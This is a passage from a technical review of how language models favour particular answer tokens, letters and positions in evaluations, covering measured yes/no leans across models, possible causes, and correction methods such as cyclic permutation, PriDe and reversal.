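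In the base models, the rise was nearly the same across texts. It averaged between 0.18 and 1.40, depending on the model, with a standard deviation across texts of 0.08 to 0.33. After further training, five of the six models showed much larger rises, from 3.67 to 10.93, and the standard deviation reached 3.14. The rise varied more partly because the trained models have more extreme log-odds in general. Even so, subtracting one constant from all answers would leave larger errors in these models, which are the ones people use.

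Half the sum has a different limitation, because it combines several influences. In both questions, "yes" is the same word, affirms the proposition, agrees with the term the question names and has the same place in the instruction. The half-sum adds up all of these influences, so it can't separate the effect of the word "yes" from the effect of affirming. A pull of −1.0 from the word and +1.0 from affirming would give a half-sum of zero. Huang found a pattern of this kind in GPT-5.6 Luna.

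The influences cancel in the half-difference whatever their source, so they don't affect the stance estimate. But the source matters to an evaluator who wants to remove the bias by changing the prompt. In this example, replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral codes would remove the −1.0 and leave the +1.0, so a question that had seemed unbiased would now have a clear bias.

### Why the pull matters most near indifference

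The same pull can reverse one answer and barely affect another. Huang describes this with a formula for the probability p that an answer favours a given side, such as approval:

p = σ((stance ± m)/s)

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) converts log-odds into a probability. Stance now runs from −1 to +1, and Huang estimates it from numerical ratings rather than yes/no questions. The susceptibility m is the size of the pull in the same units. It is added to stance when the favoured token stands for approval and subtracted when the token stands for disapproval. The parameter s describes how gradually the answer changes with stance. If s is small, the model switches abruptly between answers. Dividing by s converts stance and pull into log-odds, so this is the additive model in different units.

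The parameter s describes how strongly a model's logits respond to the stance. It is separate from the sampling temperature, which rescales the logits after the model has computed them. Huang ran every model at temperature 1 and still found about a thirtyfold range in s.

Take a model with m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, and compare an act that it firmly approves of with one that it only just approves of:

| Stance | Favoured token means approval | Favoured token means disapproval | Gap |
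|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 99.8% approve | 95.3% approve | 4.5 points |
| +0.1 | 88.1% approve | 26.9% approve | 61 points |

The gap in log-odds is 2m/s, or 3, in both rows, but a shift of that size changes a probability close to 100% much less than one near 50%. The more likely answer changes only when the stance is within m of zero, which is true of 0.1 but not of 0.9. A larger s would bring the near-tied answers closer to 50%. At s = 1, they would be 60% and 45%, a gap of 15 points, even though the susceptibility is the same.

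Huang's data follow this pattern. The two versions of a question gave the same result when a model clearly preferred one option in a dilemma, but differed in a consistent direction when it was nearly indifferent. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that judge pairs of responses, with position bias greatest when the responses are close in quality.

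The average bias on a set of questions therefore depends on which questions are in it. Suppose the example model answers 18 questions, 15 like the first row of the table and three like the second. The average gap is 14 points. If the proportions are reversed, the same model has an average gap of 52 points. A small measured bias can mean that the model is robust or only that the questions were easy for it. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem, because the bias score that Ok and colleagues analysed will be low for any model with few changing answers, however lopsided those answers are.

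Three of Huang's configurations had almost no average bias, but each needs a different interpretation. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to indifferent on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a substantial bias would probably have been visible. Gemini 3 Flash was close to indifferent on only three, so a bias had little chance to appear. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched between answers so abruptly that the data provide little evidence about its susceptibility. Even for GPT-5.4 mini, the uncertainty interval includes biases that would count as substantial in other models.

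### Objections

Asking the same question many times does not solve the problem. In the log-odds example, the standard error of the share of "yes" replies falls from 14 percentage points with ten replies to 1.4 points with a thousand. But the share settles at 27%, which includes the pull, rather than at the 62% that the stance alone would produce. A majority vote makes this worse, since a thousand replies will almost certainly contain more "No" than "Yes". *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) makes the general point that majority voting reduces random variation but increases confidence in the wrong answer if the model is systematically wrong.

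More samples also can't settle what a "Yes" means. Huang and colleagues note that an English speaker who disagrees can answer either "Yes" or "No" to "Do you not agree?", so repeated "Yes" replies to that question would not show whether the model agrees.

It helps to change the prompt and check whether the answers change in a consistent direction. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares the verdicts of judge models before and after swapping the order of two responses. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 908 verdicts depended on the order. The model chose whichever response came second in 794 of these cases and whichever came first in only one. Random variation would have produced similar numbers of each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts, 68 for the second response and 38 for the first, so its preference was much weaker.

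Setting the temperature to 0 removes random variation but also hides the pull. The example model would answer "No" to both questions every time, and the evaluator couldn't calculate the stance from those answers. Other temperatures don't remove the pull either, because they rescale it together with the stance.

Laubrock's results show how much information is lost by recording only the more likely answer. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, but its log-odds varied from text to text. A constant answer may also depend on the prompt. The base version of OLMo 2, an open model, classified 89% of short chat messages as AI-written with one order of the answer words and 0% with the other.

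A high probability for an answer token doesn't show that the model is sure of its judgment, because a pull toward that token can also raise the probability. In the log-odds example, the probability of "No" is 73% for "Do you approve?" and 88% for "Do you oppose?". Both figures are high because the pull toward "No" contributes to both. If they measured confidence in a judgment, the model would be fairly sure that it doesn't approve and even surer that it doesn't oppose.

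Training can also make token probabilities more extreme without making the answers better. Among texts of the same kind, the standard deviation of the log-odds was 0.21 to 0.53 in Laubrock's base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in their trained versions. Yet on average, the trained versions were worse at telling human texts from AI texts.

Finally, a model with high benchmark accuracy may still have a strong pull toward one answer, because accuracy combines a model's ability to tell cases apart with its readiness to give a particular answer. Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini were almost equally accurate at deciding when to call a tool (65% and 64%, counting both kinds of case equally). Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called one, while Phi-3.5-mini called one in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

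Reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" reveals such differences. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the lower of the two figures for its baseline, because their average can look good even if one is very poor.

High accuracy on both kinds of question doesn't rule out a pull, because a model's knowledge can favour the correct answer so strongly that the pull rarely changes the answer. Suppose the example model's knowledge contributes 6.0 to the log-odds of the correct answer on every factual question. With its pull of −1.5 on "yes", it would choose correctly 98.9% of the time when the answer is "yes" and 99.9% of the time when it is "no". But it would still usually answer "No" when asked whether it approves of an act it slightly favours.

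## How strong token preferences are, and where they come from

The pull of −1.5 in the earlier examples was hypothetical. Researchers have measured real pulls, but each study reports its own statistic, so it helps to convert the results to one scale, the yes–no lean. For a set of questions to which an unbiased model should answer "yes" half the time, the lean is the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers. It ranges from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes". A model that answers "yes" to 92% of the questions has a lean of +0.84.

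The lean combines the preference for a word, verdict attachment, and any effect of the order in which the prompt lists the two words. The same is true of half the sum in a flip pair.

### Leans towards "yes" and "no"

The most recent measurements, from October 2026, come from the moral stories of Huang and colleagues, on which every model favoured "no". Averaged over six languages, the lean was −0.10 for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol, −0.20 for Claude Opus 5 and −0.38 for Qwen3.8-27B, which means that Qwen answered "no" about 69% of the time. (The published figures are half as large, because the researchers divide the difference by two.)

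The token preference was strongest for stories about acceptable acts, weaker for contested stories, and weakest for clear violations. If it depended only on how undecided a model was, it should have been strongest for the contested stories. Perhaps the models were less sure about the acceptable acts than people are.

The same models also answered with letters that stood for whole propositions, such as "Z: I oppose what Elsa did". In this format they slightly preferred the term named in the question. In a yes/no question that preference favours "yes", so it can't explain the lean towards "no" and, if anything, makes that lean look smaller than it is.

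Huang's earlier study of moral dilemmas balanced the order of "yes" and "no" and found larger leans in some models. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 85% of the time, a lean of −0.70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of −0.40. Neither showed clear verdict attachment when it answered with "A" and "B", so the word "no" itself is the likely cause. The figure for Sonnet 4.5 is less certain than the others, because only 43% of its planned sets of matched questions had a readable answer to every version. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes".

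*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports the most extreme token preferences. It tested 29 models on inferences with words like "probably" and "might". In one prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" Other prompts contain invalid inferences, and each question also has a negated version, such as one beginning "Is it false that".

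Averaging over the four combinations (valid or invalid, plain or negated) cancels any general tendency to accept or reject inferences. A model that treated every inference as invalid would answer "No" to the plain questions and "Yes" to the negated ones, so its average lean would be zero. A lean in this test therefore has to come from a preference for the answer word itself or from a tendency to affirm regardless of what the question asks.

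The models answered without reasoning wherever the settings allowed it. Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in its family, had a lean of +0.84, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, had −0.66. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off, had +0.82. The commercial models had smaller leans: +0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, −0.25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.34 for GPT-5.4 mini.

These questions were hard for the models. Only nine of the 29 scored above 50% both when "Yes" was correct and when "No" was. So the extreme preferences show how models answer when they can't solve the problem, which is when a token preference affects the answer most. They don't show that Qwen 3 0.6B would answer "Yes" to an easy question whose answer is "No".

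Open models also prefer certain tokens when the questions are easier. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on arithmetic, short reading exercises and everyday knowledge. Many questions came in nearly identical pairs with opposite answers, such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" The prompt contained two solved examples.

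All the models leaned towards "No", most of them moderately. The strength of the lean varied with the questions, even for a single model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to 91% of the reading questions but 69% of the questions about the properties of things. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that yes–no bias was highly variable across 16 open models and had no common direction.

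### Letters, digits and signs

Models can have similar preferences among arbitrary labels. Huang used pairs of labels and varied independently which label stood for approval and which option came first, so the results separate the label from its position and its meaning. The table gives the share of answers with the first label minus the share with the second, for models without reasoning:

| Model | A over B | 1 over 2 | + over − |
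|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | +0.01 | −0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.40 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.05 | +0.06 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.12 | −0.19 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.15 |

Opus 5 chose "B" about 66% of the time but had no preference between "1" and "2", so testing it only with digits would have missed its bias with letters. Haiku 4.5 was nearly neutral on both letters and digits but strongly favoured the minus sign over the plus sign. The signs aren't fully arbitrary, though, since a plus suggests approval and a minus disapproval.

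Preferences were generally stronger for words that mean yes and no, including in other languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning had a preference of −0.05 between "1" and "2" but −0.24 between the Chinese words for yes and no. When a model reasoned at length, its label preferences mostly disappeared. Opus 5's preference for "B" went from −0.32 to +0.02 at the maximum reasoning setting.

Bhatt and Ivanova found stronger biases with three labels than with "Yes" and "No". The models read two sentences and were asked to answer "1" if the second followed from the first, "2" if it contradicted the first and "0" if it did neither. Most models strongly favoured "1", and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B never answered "2". Each digit kept the same meaning throughout, so the results don't show whether the models favoured the token "1" or were too ready to conclude that one sentence follows from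 another. Swapping the digits' meanings would have distinguished these explanations.

The same models spread their answers more evenly over A, B, C and D on MMLU. *MORABLES* also found that changing the labels had little effect on its results overall, although some open models showed a token preference.

### Choices between ordinary words

Knowledge and moral judgment play no part when a question has no right answer. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, a small technical report, Alonso (2026) had 42 models choose between two ordinary words, such as "river" and "forest", and reply with only the chosen word. Each model saw each of the 30 pairs ten times in each order, at a temperature of 0.7.

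The models chose the first word 67.5% of the time. They also strongly preferred particular words, even when the results were averaged over the two orders. They chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time, "quiet" over "loud" 87.1% and "blue" over "red" 74.4%.

Here the word is both the answer token and the content of the option, so we can't tell from the results whether the models prefer the token "sweet" or sweetness itself. But context can easily override such a preference. The preference for "sweet" determined most answers only because nothing else in the prompt favoured either word. When the prompt began with a short sentence about black coffee, the share of "bitter" answers rose from 10.1% to 99.8%. In log-odds, the preference against "bitter" was about 2.2, and the sentence shifted it by more than 8, though both figures are rough because they pool many models.

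### Whether the direction can be predicted

An evaluator who knew in advance which way a model leans could correct for it without measuring it. The model's family is a poor guide. These are the yes–no leans from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, from the smallest model in each family to the largest:

| Family | Lean by model size |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B: +0.84, 1.7B: +0.53, 4B: −0.57, 8B: +0.28, 14B: −0.39, 32B: −0.17 |
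| Gemma 3 | 270M: +0.16, 1B: +0.74, 4B: +0.19, 12B: −0.02, 27B: +0.03 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B: −0.66, E4B: −0.19, 12B: −0.13, 31B: −0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7B: +0.39, 14B: +0.82, 32B: +0.73 |

The direction of the preference changes three times within Qwen 3. The 4B model was restricted to answering "Yes" or "No" because it otherwise often gave neither, but the direction also changes between the 8B and 14B models, which did not need this restriction. Size is a better guide to the preference's strength than to its direction. In most families, the largest models have weaker preferences than the smallest, though DeepSeek-R1 is an exception.

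Huang concludes that the models' preferences don't consistently follow release date or scale. All four Gemma 4 models leaned towards "No", while the older Gemma 3 models leaned towards "Yes" or hardly at all. Among Claude models, the change went the other way, from a strong lean towards "no" in Sonnet 4.5 to a slight one towards "yes" in Sonnet 5.

The most consistent pattern is a preference for "no", which Huang and colleagues found in every model and language they tested. Braun (2025) reported the same preference in English. The strength of the preference was still hard to predict across models and languages, because 56% of its variation was specific to particular pairings of a model with a language and couldn't be explained by the average for either.

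A model's lean can also disappear or reverse when the subject changes. GPT-5.4 mini had a lean of −0.34 on the logic questions but about zero on moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lean of +0.10 on logic and −0.27 on dilemmas where the prompt listed "yes" first. Position preferences can reverse too. Ovcharov found that Sonnet 4.6 rarely chose the first answer on exam questions, but it chose the first option 67% of the time in Alonso's word pairs.

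Predictions work better when the model, the prompt and the kind of question stay the same. Huang used Haiku 4.5's answers to twenty dilemmas to predict its average lean on ten new ones before looking at any of the new yes/no answers. The predicted average was −0.44 and the measured average was −0.49. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20 between predicted and measured leans.

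Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a bias estimate from one setup could correct the bias in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit of an estimate made for the new setup. This happened in 22% of cases when only the dataset changed, and in 10% when only the model or only the prompt format changed. Estimates rarely transferred between models even though the models were from the same family.

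A model's biases may change even when its name does not. Between June and August 2026, an effect of option order in Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, although the provider lists the model as unchanged. The difference between its answers to "approve" and "oppose" questions stayed at −0.27. Huang could not identify the cause, and the comparison covered only 11 groups of matched questions. The company that runs an open model can also matter. In Alonso's data, how often a single open model chose the first option varied by up to 8 percentage points between companies.

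### Explanations from the training text and the prompt

The simplest explanation for a token preference is that models favour tokens that are common in their training text. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) found this kind of bias in early models, according to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*.

Word frequency alone predicts current preferences poorly. In Alonso's word pairs, the more common word won in only 19 of 30 cases, and the difference in frequency explained about 5% of the variation. "Sharp" is roughly 14 times as common as "mellow", but the models chose "mellow" 70% of the time.

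Of Huang's 23 configurations, 21 favoured "B" over "A", though most did so only slightly. Word frequency would predict the opposite, because "A" is also an English word and is far more common than "B". Frequency also doesn't easily explain why some models strongly favour "Yes" and others "No". Developers draw on much of the same public text, so the same word is probably more common in every model's training data.

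*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* applies a similar argument to a debate about why people tend to answer "Yes". This tendency, called acquiescence, might come from social pressure or from imitating the language people hear. Language models learn by imitation, so if imitation were enough to cause the bias, models should share it. Their biases vary, which counts against imitation as a sufficient explanation.

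Frequency may still explain the preference, because how often a token appears in a particular context could matter more than how often it appears overall. Examples are "B" after "Answer:" or "No" after a question about someone's conduct. Alonso's test doesn't rule this out, since it used only each word's overall frequency. Testing it would require counting how often each token appears in such contexts in a model's training text.

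Solved examples in the prompt are another source of bias. Zhao and colleagues found that models tended to repeat the most frequent answer in the examples (majority-label bias) and answers near the end (recency bias). If five examples have the answers B, C, B, B and D, majority-label bias favours "B" and recency bias favours "D".

This explains why a model's preferred letter can change when an evaluator adds examples to the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues saw in LLaMA 30B. It can't explain the preferences in the studies of logic, moral dilemmas and word pairs, because their prompts contained no examples.

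### Tokenisation

Whether an evaluator reads an answer letter with or without its preceding space affects accuracy and rankings, and *Mind the Gap* found that it also affects how well a model's probabilities match its accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.4 percentage points without the space and 1.7 points with it.

Digits are a useful control. Llama 3.1 always splits a space and a digit into two tokens, so both methods read the same token. With digits as labels, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% either way, while with letters it scored 61.5% without the space and 63.9% with it. The difference with letters therefore comes from the choice of token, not another part of the procedure.

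*Mind the Gap* measured accuracy, not how strongly models favoured each letter. Its results show that "D" and "D" with a space can receive different probabilities in the same prompt, but not that tokenisation creates a preference for "D" over "A". Both letters come in the same two variants, so something else must make one letter more likely than the other.

### Post-training

Post-training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one, could create a preference if, for example, the training answers contained more refusals and corrections than agreement. Bhatt and Ivanova compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and usually found the opposite, a more even spread of answers after tuning. These are the sizes of the yes–no leans for Llama 3.1 8B, without their direction:

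| Questions | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Reading | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Properties of things | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Everyday situations | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The tuned model was also better at the tasks, with 86.6% accuracy on the reading questions compared with 59.0% for the base model. High accuracy can hide a token preference, so the tuned model's smaller lean toward "No" may reflect better performance rather than a weaker preference for that token.

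Laubrock's experiment with AI-written texts suggests that post-training can also strengthen the influence of factors unrelated to the text being judged. The strongest token preferences on the logic questions also appeared in post-trained models. Post-training changes token preferences, but not always in the same direction.

### Components inside the network

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers (a vector) for every token. Attention heads within each layer move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An attention weight measures how much a head takes from each token. Researchers can inspect these weights, or switch a head off and see how the answer changes.

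*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla finds the letter of the correct option. It identified "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the correct option and make that letter more likely. The heads seem to represent a label partly as the nth item in a list, but this explained only part of their behavior when random labels replaced A, B, C and D.

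*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) divides the process into two stages, in which a model first decides on an option and then binds it to its label. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes attention heads that belong to the first stage, since they attend mainly to the text of the options rather than the labels.

A bias in the first stage, choosing an option, could appear as a position preference, and a bias in the second, producing its symbol, could appear as a token preference. Models may differ in which stage is biased, which would fit the conflicting evidence about letters and positions, but this is an inference from how the circuits work. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), another study of how models bind symbols to options, names label bias as only one reason binding can fail.

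*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) looks for the source of the lean towards "No" in the model's attention heads. It uses prompts that list "Yes" and "No" as the permitted answers and looks for heads that attend more to "No". It scores each head by multiplying the total attention to the two words by the logarithm of the ratio of "No" to "Yes". A head with a weight of 0.30 on "No" and 0.10 on "Yes" scores 0.40 × ln 3, or 0.44. A head with weights of 0.03 and 0.01 has the same ratio but scores only 0.04, because it attends little to either word.

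*A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this score fell substantially when the prompt included facts that supported the answer, but only modestly when the model reasoned for itself. This fits the finding that a token preference has the most influence when a model lacks the information to answer.

The order of "Yes" and "No" in the instruction has to vary, as the answers themselves must, before the score can count as evidence of a preference for one of the words. An attention head that reads "No" from the prompt can't explain a preference for "No" when the prompt doesn't contain the word.

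*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) provides stronger causal evidence about a related error. Models sometimes complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Switching off certain attention components largely restored the preference for a correct completion, so these components had been overriding a mechanism that handled the negation correctly. The paper traces the bias to pre-training, the stage that produces the base model. This shows that a model can process a question correctly and still output the wrong word, although the error here involves a word associated with the prompt rather than a constant preference for an answer token.

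### Evidence for the final layers

In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of letter preferences at the end of the network. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct favoured "D" and Bloomz 7B favoured "A". In both models, the imbalance was greater among their wrong answers.

To locate the bias, one study showed a model the same question with its options in different orders. The study averaged the model's internal vectors separately for orders that led to correct answers and orders that led to wrong ones, subtracted the correct average from the wrong one, and averaged these differences over 32 questions. The resulting "bias vector" was largest in the last layers.

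The output matrix converts the final vector into logits. They next set to zero the 32 rows of this matrix that interacted most with the bias vector. Llama 3's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 52.3% to 56.7%, and its choices were spread more evenly across the options. Bloomz also improved, with 128 rows set to zero. Mistral 7B hardly changed, going from 67.4% to 67.2%.

The improvement in two models suggests that the removed rows contributed to the bias. It doesn't show that the bias starts there, because any difference between two answers has to reach the final layers before it can affect the output. The bias vector also contains every difference between wrong and right answers, not just letter preference. The method for choosing rows adds up their effects on the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't single out the rows that affect the answer letters.

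The way Choi and colleagues scored answers may also have affected the preferences they measured. For each letter, they added the logits of the versions with and without a space, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.40 without the space and 0.0001 with it, while "B" has 0.01 in both versions. The model would write "A" far more often than "B", but the product is 0.00004 for "A" and 0.0001 for "B", so this method records "B". Bhatt and Ivanova avoided the problem by adding the probabilities instead.

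### How much the causes explain

The effect of examples in the prompt is well understood, and tokenisation clearly affects which probability an evaluator reads. Neither explains the preferences that appear when the prompt has no examples and the labels use the same kind of token. Studies of model internals show where in the model these preferences might act, but not why a model acquired them or why it favours one token over another.

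Any explanation based on training text has to account for differences within model families. Developers usually train the sizes of one family on much the same text, yet Qwen 3 8B leaned towards "Yes" and Qwen 3 14B towards "No". The text may barely determine the direction, so that small differences in size, post-training or the network's random starting values decide it. Training the same model several times with different starting values would show how much the direction depends on chance.

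## Separating content from letter by reordering and calibration

An evaluator can remove a letter preference from a model's answers without knowing why the model has it. Lettered options are easier to correct for than "Yes" and "No" because "A" has no meaning until the prompt gives it one, so any option can go under any letter without changing the question. "Yes" already has a meaning, and making it stand for disapproval requires a different question.

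### Asking in several orders

The most direct method is to ask each question in several orders, note how probable each option is in each order, and average the results. Full permutation uses every possible order. With n options there are n! orders, which is 24 for four options, 120 for five, and more than 3.6 million for the ten options of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Cyclic permutation needs only n orders. It makes each new one by moving the last option to the top:

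```
Order 1    Order 2    Order 3    Order 4
A. w       A. z       A. y       A. x
B. x       B. w       B. z       B. y
C. y       C. x       C. w       C. z
D. z       D. y       D. x       D. w
```

Every option appears once under every letter, so a letter preference affects all options equally. The order of adjacent options is less balanced, since w stands directly above x in three of the four orders. Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of orders that paired every option with every letter once, so the choice among such sets probably matters little on average.

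### How PriDe estimates the label prior

Cyclic permutation multiplies the number of queries by n. Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe (short for "debiasing with prior estimation") to get much of the benefit for less. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two factors. One is the label prior, the probability the model gives the letter before considering the content of the options. The other is the content probability, which reflects how good an answer the model takes the option to be:

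P_observed(letter) = P_prior(letter) × P_content(option under that letter) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P_observed(letter) = log P_prior(letter) + log P_content(option) − log Z

The method then has five steps:

1. Ask a question in all n cyclic orders and record the log-probability of each letter.
2. Average the n values for each letter. Every option has been under "A" once, so the content term for "A" is now an average over all the options. The same is true of every other letter, which makes the content term identical for all of them. The average of log Z is identical too.
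3. The averages now differ between letters only because of the prior. Applying the softmax function to them gives the prior for this question.
4. Repeat this for about 5% of the questions and average the priors.
5. Ask each remaining question once, divide the probability of each letter by its average prior, and renormalise.

The procedure doesn't require knowing the correct answers. With four options, it takes an average of 1.15 queries per question, because 5% of the questions need four queries and the rest need one.

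Take a question with two options, x and y. The model gives "A" a probability of 70% when x is under A, and 60% when x is under B:

| Arrangement | "A" | "B" | Log-odds of "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x under A, y under B | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| y under A, x under B | 60% | 40% | 0.41 |

The average of the two log-odds is 0.63, or a prior of about 65% for "A". Half their difference is 0.22, or a content probability of about 55% for x. A single query would have given 70% for x in the first arrangement or 40% in the second, so the model would have seemed either to favour x clearly or to reject it.

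With this prior, the evaluator can correct another question after asking it once. Suppose the model gives "A" 60% and "B" 40%. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.60/0.65 = 0.92 and 0.40/0.35 = 1.14, which renormalise to 45% and 55%, so the correction changes the answer from "A" to "B".

Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on 20 models, using prompts with no solved examples. The table gives average changes in percentage points. Spread is again the standard deviation of recall across letters.

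| Method | Queries per question | ARC spread | ARC accuracy | CommonsenseQA spread | CommonsenseQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic permutation | 4 or 5 | −8.6 | +5.7 | −11.2 | +7.9 |
| PriDe | 1.15 or 1.2 | −5.6 | +1.3 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| Letters removed | 1 | −5.1 | −2.9 | −6.2 | −7.0 |

PriDe achieved over 60% of the reduction with less than a third of the queries. Cyclic permutation's larger accuracy gains probably come in part from combining several answers to the same question, which can help even a model with no letter preference. PriDe mostly changed answers that the model was unsure of. For llama-30B on MMLU, it changed 11.8% of the answers. Of these, 31% went from wrong to right, 25% went from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another.

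The correction can also add bias to a model that had little. The spread of llama-2-70B rose from 4.1 to 5.7 on MMLU and from 2.3 to 5.2 on ARC. A likely reason is that the errors in the estimated prior were larger than the bias the correction was supposed to remove.

### Where PriDe's assumptions fail

PriDe applies one average prior to every question. Zheng and colleagues support this with their finding that the estimate hardly changed whether they used 2% or 20% of the questions, but a stable average doesn't mean that individual questions are close to it. Suppose the model has no letter preference on a particular question and gives "A" 55% because it slightly favours that option's content. Dividing by an average prior of 65% lowers this to 40% and reverses an answer that was already right.

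Results from Ok and colleagues suggest that the average prior fits many questions poorly. If a question had the same prior in every order and the evaluator removed exactly that prior, the model would choose the same option in every order. But when Ok and colleagues applied PriDe to their 41 models, the share of questions whose answers changed with the order stayed almost the same. Those answers became more evenly distributed over the letters, so PriDe removed the average preference but left most of the dependence on order. Ok and colleagues don't determine how much of the remainder comes from estimation errors and how much from preferences specific to a question.

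Another possible cause is that letter and content don't act independently. The product formula treats an option as equally good in every position, but a model may judge an option differently after reading a better or worse one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's results for GPT-4 suggest the same, since the advantage of a position seemed to depend on where the rival option was. A single prior per letter can't represent that dependence.

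Even a perfect estimate of the content probability may include more than the model's judgment. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) treats popularity as a further prior, which favours well-known options whatever the question. This prior follows an option from letter to letter, so reordering can't remove it. The paper's correction divides by an estimate of this prior, which raised the accuracy of eight models by 16 to 50 percentage points when the wrong options were popular. However, fitting the correction requires some questions with known answers. For opinions, it also isn't clear that favouring popular options is an error, since a model may prefer a popular film for the qualities that made it popular.

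Evidence on whether a prior transfers between subjects is mixed. Zheng and colleagues estimated priors on one of five domains (four parts of MMLU, plus ARC) and applied them to the others. The bias usually fell, but accuracy dropped slightly when the domains were far apart, as between MMLU's science or humanities questions and ARC's school science questions. Transfer was also somewhat worse with five solved examples in the prompt. They recommend estimating the prior again whenever the subject changes, which takes little computation.

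Bhatt and Ivanova report less encouraging results, with corrections seldom keeping 80% of their benefit in a new setup. On average, a correction taken from another dataset with the same answer format raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while one taken from another model or prompt format left accuracy unchanged and slightly increased the bias. Transfer sometimes worked in one direction but not the other. These tests included yes/no questions and used a different correction, so they don't directly contradict the results for PriDe, but they are a reason to check an old estimate before reusing it.

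PriDe's prior also includes the effect of position, because "A" is always the top option. Dividing by the prior removes both effects, so this doesn't matter if the evaluator wants only the content probability. But the 65% in the worked example doesn't measure token preference alone, and it would be wrong for a prompt that listed B first.

### Combining a question with its reversal

Wei and colleagues proposed a form of reordering that needs only two queries. The evaluator asks a question with its options in the given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities of each option. With four options, an option at A moves to D and an option at B moves to C. If the model favours A over D, each option at the ends gets the advantage once and the disadvantage once, so the effect cancels. A preference for the outer letters over the inner ones does not cancel, because an option at A is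 still on the outside when it moves to D. Ok and colleagues found that about half of the typical letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, was of the kind that does not cancel.

They compared this method with PriDe on questions with at least three options:

| Method | Range of accuracy across letters | Pairs of models that change rank | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – |
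| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points |
| Reversal | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points |

The first column of results shows how much accuracy changes when all the correct answers are placed under one letter. By this measure, PriDe and reversal are about equally good. But after PriDe, the order of the options still changed which of two models scored higher as often as before, and only reversal reduced this. An evaluator who wants to rank models therefore has a reason to run the second query that reversal requires.

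Reversal also raised the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order. That share rose by 6.2 points, more than twice the gain in accuracy.

A correction can be a learned function instead of a constant for each letter. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes CalibraEval, which compares reordered versions of unlabelled questions to learn a function from observed probabilities to unbiased ones. The paper's own method instead trains the bias out of the model. That may produce a better model, but an evaluator who wants to know about the existing model would then be measuring a different one.

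### Asking a question with no content

Contextual calibration estimates the prior without reordering anything. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) replaced the text to be classified with a string that should carry no information, such as "N/A". In one prompt, GPT-3 saw one negative and one positive example film review, and was then asked to classify "N/A". It assigned "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned 50%.

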